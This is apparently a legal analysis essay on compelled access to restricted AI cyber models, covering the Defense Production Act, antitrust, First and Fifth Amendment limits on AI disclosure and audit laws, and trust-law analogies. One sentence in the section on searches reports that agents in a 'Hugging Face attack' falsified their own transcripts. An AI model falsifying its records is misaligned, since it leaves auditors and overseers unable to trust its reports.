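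Neither case decided whether the government can make a developer supply a model on terms it rejects. The Pentagon would have had a strong case for ordering Claude as Anthropic already sold it. An order for Claude without the two limits is much more doubtful. The Pentagon could argue that the limits were contract clauses and that the product was the same without them. Anthropic could argue that it had never sold an unrestricted service, and that an order to retrain a model went beyond putting one customer ahead of another. A court might well treat removing a contract clause differently from retraining a model, because retraining requires engineering work.

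The dispute also shows how limited the government's power as a customer is. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by May. Parts of the government still wanted Mythos and had to ask for it like anyone else. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that civilian agencies were discussing access with the company while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court.

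#### What this means for the new security firm

A private firm can't issue a rated order on its own account, but it can pass one on. If the Pentagon gave our firm a rated contract to test military software, the firm would have to use the same rating when ordering what it needed from suppliers, and the developer would have to accept the order unless an exception applied. The developer would probably argue that the firm had failed its normal vetting.

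So the firm's best chance under the act depends on an official who wants it to have the model, and that official could probably get the same result by calling the developer. A firm that protects village clinics and has no government contract has no way to start the process. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

### Can competition law force a sale?

Companies can normally choose their customers. American and European law make exceptions for a company with great power over a market, and the European exceptions are wider.

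#### The United States

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales, probably to hurt its rival.

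The court narrowed that opening in *Trinko* (2004). A customer accused the telephone company Verizon of giving rivals poor access to its local network, which a telecoms statute required it to share. The court held that this wasn't an antitrust violation. Verizon had never chosen to sell that access. The court also thought that forced sharing might discourage investment and that judges were badly suited to setting its terms. It described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

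The federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2020 case against the chipmaker Qualcomm that a refusal to supply can be illegal if the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, if its only conceivable reason was to give up money now to exclude competitors and earn more later, and if it sells the same product to similar customers.

The new security firm could meet the last condition, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their restricted models to other security firms, but it would struggle with almost all the others.

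The firm would first have to show that the developer had monopoly power. Anthropic and OpenAI compete in this field, and more than 100 security experts wrote in June that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The firm could cite Anthropic's own results, in which Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on one cybersecurity test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent. But according to a footnote, each developer used its own set of tasks, so the scores don't show that one model is better.

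The firm also had no earlier arrangement with the developer that could be ended. A Glasswing member that lost its access would have a case closer to *Aspen*. Either would still have to overcome the developer's quite plausible explanation that it was keeping a hacking tool out of the wrong hands.

The explanation would look weaker if the developer refused mainly its competitors. Anthropic sells a product called Claude Security that now runs on Mythos 5.2, so some of the firms it vets are also its rivals. An internal message proposing to reject an applicant to protect that product would greatly strengthen the applicant's case. But the applicant could not demand such messages until its complaint survived a motion to dismiss, and without them it would have little to put in the complaint. The law would be stricter if two developers agreed to refuse the same firm, because competitors have much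 less freedom to agree on whom to exclude than one company has to decide alone.

#### The European Union

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. Three cases define when refusing to supply counts as abuse.

In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. The publisher lost because it could distribute its newspaper by post or through shops.

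In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court upheld a Commission order requiring Microsoft to give rivals the technical information their server software needed to work properly with Windows. It found that the information was indispensable, that Microsoft's refusal to supply it threatened effective competition and held back technical development, and that Microsoft had no good justification for refusing. The Commission later fined Microsoft €899 million for charging too much for the information, and the court cut the fine to €860 million.

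The *Android Auto* judgment (2025) made it easier to compel access to some products. Google had kept Enel X's electric-car charging app off its system for cars. The Court of Justice held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as itself. Enel X needed to show only that access would make its app more attractive. Google could still refuse if giving the app access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

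A European security firm that was denied access to Mythos would lose under *Bronner*, because it could use a rival's model or an openly available one. Its stronger argument, under *Android Auto*, would be that Anthropic had already opened the model to hundreds of outsiders. Anthropic would reply that Google built its system to attract outside apps, whereas Mythos was only ever open to users Anthropic had vetted. If Anthropic sold the model only for customers' internal use, I think a court would probably side with it. Its case would weaken as it let chosen security companies build products on the model, which it has begun to allow in limited forms.

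The firm must also prove dominance, which EU law usually presumes at a market share above 50 per cent. There is no obvious market yet in which one developer has that share. The developer would also have a strong security defence, though a court would expect it to apply its criteria consistently. The developer couldn't easily claim that the firm was too risky if it had already given access to a competitor with worse controls.

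Time is another obstacle. Enel X first asked Google for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice did not rule until 2025. A cyber model withheld today would be obsolete long before a case that slow ended. The Commission can order interim measures, but rarely does.

### Who should get these tools?

Supporters of wider access worry about the defenders left off the lists. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the letter in which security experts argued that taking away the best defensive tools without good reason helps America's adversaries, whose own models are only months behind. Delay also matters because Anthropic expects similar capabilities to spread soon.

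Selective access also has financial consequences. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, and both compete with security firms that weren't. Axios describes the developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity and notes that selective access lets them earn money from dangerous capabilities while controlling them. Government involvement makes the choice of who gets access more political but no more open. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), complained in June of "No law. No process. No oversight."

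The June directive made no exception for allied countries, barring British citizens on the same terms as Russian ones. NATO reportedly had access to the earlier Mythos Preview, which shows that allies can be let in, but an ally that depends on an American model can also lose it overnight without explanation. That risk is an argument for Europe to develop its own models or negotiate guarantees between governments, because European competition law can't override an American export order inside the United States.

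The case for restriction is also strong. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A criminal with the same tool could have found many of them. Anthropic admits that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so it can't rely only on safeguards inside the model and also has to consider who is using it. The risk of leaks helps explain why both companies require strong login security and Anthropic caps the number of people in its higher tiers. OpenAI concedes that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

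More access doesn't guarantee safer software, because someone still has to repair each flaw, and volunteer projects are often short of people to do it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in credits that Anthropic has set aside for groups that help such projects. A defender who receives a tested repair may not need the model, and supplying repairs seems the better way to help a small hospital with no security staff, though it doesn't help a skilled firm whose business is finding the flaws.

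For that firm, a right to a fair decision looks more realistic than a right to the model, much as a beneficiary of a trust can often demand proper consideration but not payment. A fair decision would need published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a review by someone with no stake in the result. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals from refused applicants, but Anthropic would have to let it overrule the company's vetting. By early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered anyone that power.

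## What legal limits protect a developer from compelled access?

AI developers have no general legal right to keep governments out of their records and systems, but the US Constitution limits how a government can compel access. A developer can object that an access law compels it to speak, takes its property without payment, or allows an unreasonable search. These objections are strongest against a law that makes a company publish its secrets or opinions, and much weaker against a confidential inspection that the company can first contest before a judge. European courts mainly ask whether a demand is proportionate to its purpose.

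The constitutional limits bind governments and people acting for them, so a developer couldn't use those limits to escape a contract that promised access to an evaluator. A company also can't withhold records by claiming a right against self-incrimination, since American courts give that right only to human beings.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts review compelled disclosures under one of three levels of scrutiny, and the choice of level often decides the case.

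| Level | What the government must show | Disclosures that courts have judged this way |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, which few laws achieve | Social media companies' reports on how they define and handle hate speech |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Drug makers' reasons for raising prices |
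| Relaxed review | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, has a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome | Fee terms in a lawyer's advertisement |

The two easier tests mostly apply to "commercial speech", meaning speech closely connected with a sale. Governments therefore argue that a disclosure rule only requires companies to tell customers what they are buying, while companies argue that it makes them take sides in a public controversy.

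#### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including who owned the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that it also compelled speech and was too vague to follow.

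On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, quotes his ruling at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He saw nothing in the law to support xAI's claim that California was trying to influence its models' views.

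Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied the relaxed standard outside misleading advertising, though he was inclined to think the law would meet that standard. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could make use of the summaries. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists the required topics and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

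The ruling is only a limited endorsement of the law. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning at trial, where evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to anyone.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question the law's open-ended list of topics invites. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the trial proceedings until the appeal ends.

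California's supporters want the appeals court to go further than Bernal did. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible if a developer has to name an unusual source, but the summaries published so far reveal little. OpenAI's mentions public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, which a competitor could have guessed. An illustrator would also learn almost nothing from it about whether a model copied her drawings.

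#### What the case means for safety records

The same lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that supports California in the case, fear that others would copy xAI's speech argument to attack other AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Rashkovich thinks the courts will probably side with California.

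A ruling on climate reports is a more immediate threat to parts of those laws. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that California could make large companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably couldn't demand emissions figures for suppliers and customers, or reports on companies' financial risks from climate change. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court applied strict scrutiny to the risk reports because they call for predictions and subjective judgements.

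SB 53 requires companies to report both facts and judgements. A report that a model injured someone resembles the emissions figures. An assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk report, because the company has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. California could reply that the assessment concerns the company's own product and helps customers decide whether to trust it, but that argument doesn't work for risk summaries on models used only inside the company, which have no customers.

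For those summaries, California's better argument is that the company reports to officials and not to the public. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit gave "several compelling reasons" to treat reports to a government more leniently, and pointed to the many such duties that already exist, from tax returns to accident reports. But it upheld the Oregon drug-price law in that case on a different ground, as a regulation of commercial speech. In 2024 it had applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring confidential reports on the risks that online services pose to children, so confidentiality alone won't protect a rule that requires companies to give opinions.

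Audits are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than written risk assessments, because an auditor who reads existing files and runs tests doesn't make the company say anything. The company could still object if it had to publish the auditor's criticism under its own name. The state can avoid this by publishing the report itself, as the Supreme Court recommended in a 1988 case about charity fundraisers.

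### Taking a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency so that it could sell pesticides. The agency could consider the data when rivals applied to sell similar products, and could publish some of it. The result depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

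- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect any. Using or publishing the data took nothing from it.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let Monsanto mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would protect them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- From October 1978 the law set out what the agency could use and publish. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

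Even for the middle period, the court did not stop the agency from using the data. It told Monsanto to claim compensation.

But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and let officials publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that Massachusetts gave the companies nothing in return, since permission to keep selling a lawful product isn't a special benefit.

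These cases leave regulators a lot of room to see trade secrets and much less to publish them. A trade secret keeps its value if the officials who read it must keep it confidential. If a state wants to publish AI test results, it should say so before developers hand them over, because breaking a promise of secrecy could be expensive. It should also offer developers something in return, although courts disagree about what counts.

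Developers can't claim a document as a trade secret just because its release would embarrass them. A training method can qualify because its value comes from rivals not knowing it. An incident log that might hurt the company's reputation doesn't qualify unless competitors could profit from it.

xAI's takings claim failed at the first stage along with its other claims, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a summary by a group that supports the law. Bernal complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. A developer that identified a specific secret would do better, especially for an older model. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but California only enacted it in September 2024, so some developers chose their data before they could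 have known about the duty. Unlike Monsanto in the middle period, though, they had no promise of secrecy from the government.

Oregon's drug-price law shows that forced publication of trade secrets may be rare in practice. Oregon officials can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 drug makers had marked more than 10,500 items as secret, and the state has never published one. The Ninth Circuit refused to strike down the power before it had been used. It found that neither the companies' likely losses, nor their reasonable expectations, nor the character of the state's action favoured them.

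The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review both parts of the Oregon ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), they ask how strictly courts should review reporting rules and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. In June 2026 the court asked the federal government for its view, as Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*. A win for the drug makers would strengthen AI developers' speech and property arguments. If the drug makers lose, AI developers could still argue that their own industry isn't yet highly regulated.

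### Entering the building

California used to let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this took property from the growers, even though the visits were temporary, because the right to keep people out is a basic part of owning land. An auditor working full time in a developer's office would be there about 2,000 hours a year, compared with at most 360 for the organisers, so a state couldn't defend the arrangement as a brief visit.

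The court still allows a government to make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a permit, licence or registration, provided the access is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. Its examples included inspections of pesticide makers, drug companies and nuclear materials. Even a permanent presence can be lawful on these terms, since the federal nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

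A judge would probably see an embedded AI evaluator as closer to a nuclear inspector than to a union organiser, because the evaluator and the inspector do similar jobs. The comparison is weaker because nobody in the United States needs a licence to train or sell an AI model, so a state has no permit that it could make conditional on access.

*Cedar Point* was about people entering land. It doesn't settle whether a remote login to a company's computers is a physical taking, so a law could reduce the risk of a taking by letting auditors work remotely. The developer could still object to the login as a search.

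### Searches and the right to a hearing first

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises and records from unreasonable searches. If the owner refuses entry, inspectors usually need a warrant, but they can get one more easily than the police can in a criminal case. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting a violation if they showed that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan.

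Before a company is penalized for refusing to hand over records, it must generally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on request, and a hotel keeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because it gave hotels no such chance. A law that fined a developer $1 million a day from the moment it refused an auditor, with no earlier hearing, would have the same fault.

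The hearing needn't give a company time to hide anything. The court noted in *Patel* that police who suspect tampering can guard a hotel's register until the hearing. An AI law could likewise order a developer to preserve its logs and the model while a judge considers its objections. Preserving both matters because some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts.

Some industries have less protection because the government regulates them so closely that owners can't expect privacy. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. Hotels didn't qualify despite a long history of regulation. AI developers probably wouldn't either, since the first state safety laws covering them took effect in 2026.

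A state can't avoid these rules simply by sending a private firm. If the law makes the firm search on the government's behalf, the Fourth Amendment can apply to the firm too.

### Proportionality in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, and the freedom to run a business. Article 52 allows the EU to limit these rights by law if the limits are necessary, proportionate and serve a genuine public interest. Showing that a document contains a trade secret is therefore not enough by itself to block access. The EU's trade secrets directive also expressly preserves rules that require companies to disclose information to authorities in the public interest.

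The Court of Justice applied this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency cited trade secrets when she asked how the check worked. The court held that the agency must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a judge, who would decide how much she could see. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the court let the EU's medicines agency release a report on a drug trial because the company hadn't explained specifically how publication would harm it.

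Proportionality limits the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. If the Commission demanded a model's weights to check whether the developer had published a copyright policy, a court would probably annul the request. It would have a much stronger case for demanding them to test whether further training brings out a dangerous ability. The Commission must also stay within the purpose it states. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections because officials had been briefed before an earlier inspection about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated subject.

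European companies have less protection than American ones before they comply. The court held in the same case that the Commission didn't need a judge's permission before an inspection, since judges could review it afterwards. Challenging an order doesn't suspend it unless the court agrees. Since *AKZO Chemie* (1986), however, the Commission has had to give a company the chance to go to court before passing its secrets to someone else, because disclosure to a competitor can't be undone.

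### A state auditor inside the company

Suppose California passed a law sending a state-appointed auditor to each large developer for three months a year, with access to training logs and incident records and permission to interview staff. In the crudest version, the auditor arrives unannounced, the company pays $1 million for each day it refuses, and the state puts the full report online. A developer could probably get this version blocked before the first visit. It provides no hearing before the penalties begin, which was the fault in the law at issue in *Patel*, and, like the Massachusetts law, it allows the state to publish secrets without offering anything in return.

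Better drafting could remove most of these problems, though each change has a cost.

| Design choice | Objection it helps to answer | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access as a condition of a licence or registration | Taking by physical entry, and sometimes taking of secrets | The state has to create a licensing system |
| A duty of confidentiality, with a public report that leaves out secrets | Taking of trade secrets | The public sees less |
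| A hearing before any penalty, with records preserved meanwhile | Unreasonable search | Some delay |
| Compensation for a proven loss | Taking of any kind | An uncertain bill for taxpayers |

The licence is the hardest of these to get right. *Cedar Point* allows inspections as a condition of a licence, but California can't necessarily make inspections lawful just by requiring a licence to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are healthy. A developer would argue that its model is closer to raisins, and California would cite the developer's own warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The state seems to have the better argument for the most capable models,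 but a court could go either way.

California could offer a clearer benefit for admitting an auditor, such as state contracts or a better defence against lawsuits. A developer would then find it hard to claim that the state had forced it to admit anyone. This option is legally safest because a developer could decline the benefit and keep the auditor out, but that also means it doesn't really compel access.

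The Constitution allows takings that the government pays for, so a court has less reason to block a law that lets developers claim compensation. Compensation for an auditor's desk space might be little more than office rent. But a leaked training method could be worth an enormous amount, so the state has good reason to take confidentiality seriously.

The law should also limit auditors to systems that bear on safety and require audits to follow a regular schedule. Judges consider such limits when they decide whether an inspection is reasonable. The limits would make it harder for an official to use an audit to punish a developer for its political views, a realistic worry after a federal judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

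### Every auditor is a possible leak

Developers' most serious practical objection is that every person with access could steal something, make a mistake or become a target for foreign spies. A government that collects a company's files may not protect them well. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. The danger grows if several states each insist on their own auditors.

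The security objection has limits, because developers already trust many employees. Prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets, and a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, so leaks can happen without outside auditors. Six more people would add little to the risk if they had similar vetting and worked on company machines under the same monitoring. Anthropic has accepted roughly that risk with METR, but it chose METR and can end the arrangement, while it couldn't dismiss a state-appointed auditor. A fair law would let developers object to a particular person for specific security reasons and have someone independent decide quickly.

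The harm from a leak depends more on what auditors see than on how many auditors there are. Leaked minutes of a launch meeting would do the public almost no harm, but a transcript of a successful cyberattack test may contain a working attack, and results from a biological test could contain dangerous instructions. A supervised reading room would reduce that risk, and a secure enclave could protect the model's weights.

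Criminal penalties also help protect trade secrets. Federal officials who disclose them without authority can go to prison for up to a year, but that statute doesn't cover state auditors, so a state would need its own law. Auditors may even improve security by finding weaknesses that staff have missed or managers have ignored.

The danger of a leak is relevant when a judge decides whether a law goes further than necessary or whether the access is proportionate, but it doesn't give a developer a separate constitutional right to refuse. The judge can often reduce the risk by ordering a safer form of access. A federal security order would be a stronger obstacle to compelled access. If the federal government repeated its June 2026 ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's models, an auditor's foreign staff would have to stop using them too, and a state audit law couldn't override the ban.

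## What can the beneficiaries of a trust demand from a trustee with discretion?

A beneficiary of a discretionary trust can demand that the trustee consider their case honestly, use the trustee's powers properly and account for the money. They usually can't demand a payment or an explanation for a refusal. People who compare AI developers with trustees are borrowing these rules, which judges developed mainly in disputes over family fortunes and charities.

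In a trust, a settlor hands property to trustees, who legally own it but must use it for others. In a fixed trust, the settlor decides the shares, so a daughter entitled to a third of the income can sue for it. In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose who in a named group receives anything, how much and when. The seventh Marquess of Londonderry set up a discretionary trust in 1934 with shares in coal mines, for the trustees to distribute among his descendants. When a dispute about it reached the Court of Appeal in *Londonderry, Re* (1964), the group had 22 members, and none could claim any capital until the trustees awarded it.

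Each beneficiary has a right to fair consideration, so the trustees must consider from time to time whether to pay anyone, and whom. Some trusts also oblige the trustees to distribute the money, leaving them only the choice of recipients. If those trustees refuse to choose, a court can appoint new ones, ask representatives of the beneficiaries to propose a scheme, or order a distribution itself, as the House of Lords held in *McPhail v Doulton* (1970). If the settlor gave the trustees only a power to pay, they may decide after proper thought to pay nobody.

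Beneficiaries have the most power when they act together. If they are all adults, can manage their own affairs and agree, they can make the trustees hand over the whole fund. This seldom happens in family trusts because the beneficiaries usually include children and people not yet born.

### When a court will interfere

Trustees must act in good faith. The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), a final appeal from Bermuda, adds three main limits, which the judges took from the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Pitt v Holt* (2013):

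1. Trustees must stay within the terms of the power. If they have a power to pay the settlor's grandchildren, they can't pay a nephew.
2. They must give adequate thought to whether and how to use the power, which includes finding out the relevant facts.
3. They must use the power for a purpose for which the settlor gave it.

*Pitt v Holt* was about the second limit. Mrs Pitt managed the affairs of her husband, who had suffered a serious head injury, and she put his compensation into a trust without realising that this would lead to a large inheritance-tax bill. For years, judges had cancelled decisions like hers if it was clear that the person deciding "would not have acted as he did" with the right considerations in mind, a rule quoted in Rudge Revenue Review (2013). The rule gave trustees a way out of tax mistakes that ordinary taxpayers rarely had.

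The Supreme Court unanimously narrowed the rule, largely confirming the Court of Appeal's decision (Tax Journal, 2013). A court can now cancel a decision on this ground only if the trustee breached a duty. A trustee who sensibly follows competent professional advice commits no breach, even if the advice is wrong. Mrs Pitt therefore lost on this point, but the court cancelled her trust on the separate ground of serious mistake.

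The ruling also requires a disappointed beneficiary to show a fault in the trustee's process, not just a bad result. Even a badly considered decision stands until a court cancels it, and the court may refuse if, for example, the beneficiary waited too long.

#### Using a power for the wrong purpose

*Grand View* was decided on the third limit. Two brothers who founded Formosa Plastics, one of Taiwan's largest business groups, set up two Bermuda trusts on the same day in May 2001. One held shares worth about US$90 million for their children and later descendants. The other held a much larger stake for charitable and business purposes and could not benefit the family. The family trust's deed gave its trustee "absolute and unfettered" discretion to add or exclude "any person" as a beneficiary. In 2005 the trustee excluded the entire family, added the trustee of the other trust and transferred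 everything to it. The founders supported this because their children would inherit great wealth anyway.

A son of one founder sued in 2018, by which time the shares were worth several times as much. He didn't have to prove dishonesty. For the purposes of the appeal, the family members suing accepted the trustee's account of the founders' wishes, and the Privy Council agreed that the trustee had kept within the wording of its power. The judges still held the transfer void, because the power existed to further the interests of at least some of the beneficiaries. The trustee could have used the power to add a beneficiary's spouse, a stepchild or a charity to which a beneficiary owed a moral obligation. The founders' later wishes couldn't change this purpose, which the court worked out from the deed and the circumstances of 2001.

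A beneficiary's best argument against a trustee with very wide powers is often that the trustee used them for something other than the trust's purpose, since broad wording alone doesn't defeat that argument. But it depends on what the settlor set up the trust to do. A settlor who wants trustees to be able to exclude every beneficiary can make that clear in the deed.

#### The American standard

The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* is an influential summary of American trust law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 87, courts supervise a trustee's discretion "only to prevent abuse of discretion". Abuse includes dishonesty, an improper motive, a failure to use any judgement, and a decision outside the bounds of reasonable judgement.

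States disagree about how far judges should consider whether a trustee acted reasonably. California law requires trustees to use a discretionary power reasonably, even if the deed leaves everything to their judgement, according to Hackard Law's *Trust Beneficiary Distributions*. Delaware's legislature told judges to follow the older, second Restatement instead. The law firm Morris Nichols explains that if the deed gives absolute discretion without setting a standard, the court should ask only whether the trustee acted dishonestly or with an improper motive. A trustee who honestly but unreasonably refused to pay for a beneficiary's surgery might therefore lose in California and win in Delaware.

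#### Why judges hold back

The settlor gave the decision to the trustees, not the courts, as Lord Justice Salmon pointed out in *Londonderry*. The trustees may have known the family for decades, while a judge hears a few days of evidence. Few people would agree to be trustees if they had to defend every choice in court.

When a court finds fault, it therefore normally cancels the decision and leaves the trustees, or their replacements, to decide again. Even then, they may lawfully decide to give the beneficiary nothing.

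### Can a beneficiary see the documents?

A beneficiary who suspects an improper purpose needs evidence, most of which is in the trustees' files. In *O'Rourke v Darbishire* (1920), Lord Wrenbury said that beneficiaries could see the trust's documents without first starting a lawsuit, because the documents were their own property.

This theory didn't settle which papers counted as trust documents. Lord Justice Danckwerts observed in *Londonderry* that the widest definition would include "advertisements for pink pills". The theory also gave little help to people who hoped for a payment from a discretionary trust but didn't yet own any of the fund.

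#### Why trustees can keep their reasons secret

The first weakness led to the dispute in *Londonderry*. The marquess's daughter thought the trustees had awarded her too little. They gave her the accounts and the documents that recorded their awards, but refused her the minutes of their meetings and their letters. The trial judge ordered them to hand these over, but the Court of Appeal reversed his order.

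Trustees had long been free to keep their reasons for discretionary decisions private. The appeal judges held that this freedom had to cover written reasons too, since otherwise trustees would have to "commit nothing to paper". Their order let the trustees withhold agendas, minutes and letters to one another or to other beneficiaries. But they had to disclose lawyers' written advice on how the trustees could lawfully use their powers.

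The rule goes back at least to *Re Beloved Wilkes's Charity* (1851), in which a father complained that a charity's trustees had chosen another boy over his son. The Lord Chancellor said a court should examine the "honesty, integrity, and fairness" of the trustees' deliberations but, with few exceptions, not whether they had reached the right answer. A court can examine any reasons trustees choose to give, so he thought it would often be prudent for them to state only that they had met, considered the matter and reached a conclusion.

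There is good reason for this secrecy in a family, because trustees may need to discuss one beneficiary's drinking or another's failing marriage, and they would speak less frankly if every relative could read the minutes. But the rule also hides the process that a court is supposed to check. A trustee who never opened the file can send the same short letter as one who agonised over the decision for a week. In the Australian case *Hartigan Nominees v Rydge* (1992), Justice Kirby, in the minority, called the older English approach outdated paternalism.

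A beneficiary who sues over an allegedly dishonest decision can get relevant documents through ordinary disclosure, where confidentiality is a much weaker objection. But courts don't allow people to sue just to look for evidence, so the beneficiary needs some grounds for suspicion first.

#### From ownership to supervision

In *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), the Privy Council replaced the ownership theory, holding that the right to seek trust documents comes from the court's power to supervise trusts. People who might benefit under a discretionary trust could therefore seek documents without owning part of the fund, but even a beneficiary with a fixed share had no automatic right to any document. If the trustees refuse a request, the beneficiary has to persuade a judge to step in, as the solicitor Andrew Walls notes.

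In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), an English High Court judge said that the *Londonderry* rule survived *Schmidt*. The case concerned a wish letter, a private, non-binding note in which a settlor tells trustees how he would like them to use their discretion. The judge held that trustees can normally keep such a letter confidential unless they think disclosure would help the trust run properly. He ordered disclosure anyway, because the trustees were about to ask the court to approve a distribution and the letter would be relevant.

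### One request, worked through

Vitali Schmidt, a senior executive of the Russian oil company Lukoil, died without a will in 1997. He had helped set up two discretionary trusts in the Isle of Man, which received more than US$105 million. The trustee, Rosewood, paid about US$14.6 million to Vitali's son Vadim, as administrator of the estate. Vadim believed this was only a fraction of what was due and asked for full accounts and information about the trusts' assets. The Isle of Man's appeal court refused because neither father nor son had owned any of the trust property.

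Under the Privy Council's approach, a court has to consider three questions:

1. Should this person get anything? Vadim asked both for his father's estate and for himself. Casemine's *Schmidt v. Rosewood Trust Ltd (Isle of Man)*, an unofficial summary, reports that the judges thought the estate's claim was strong, because the trustee had allocated large sums for his father and might not have accounted for all of them. Vadim's own claim was good under one trust, where his father's wish letter supported him. Under the other, unclear drafting left it uncertain whether he could benefit at all.
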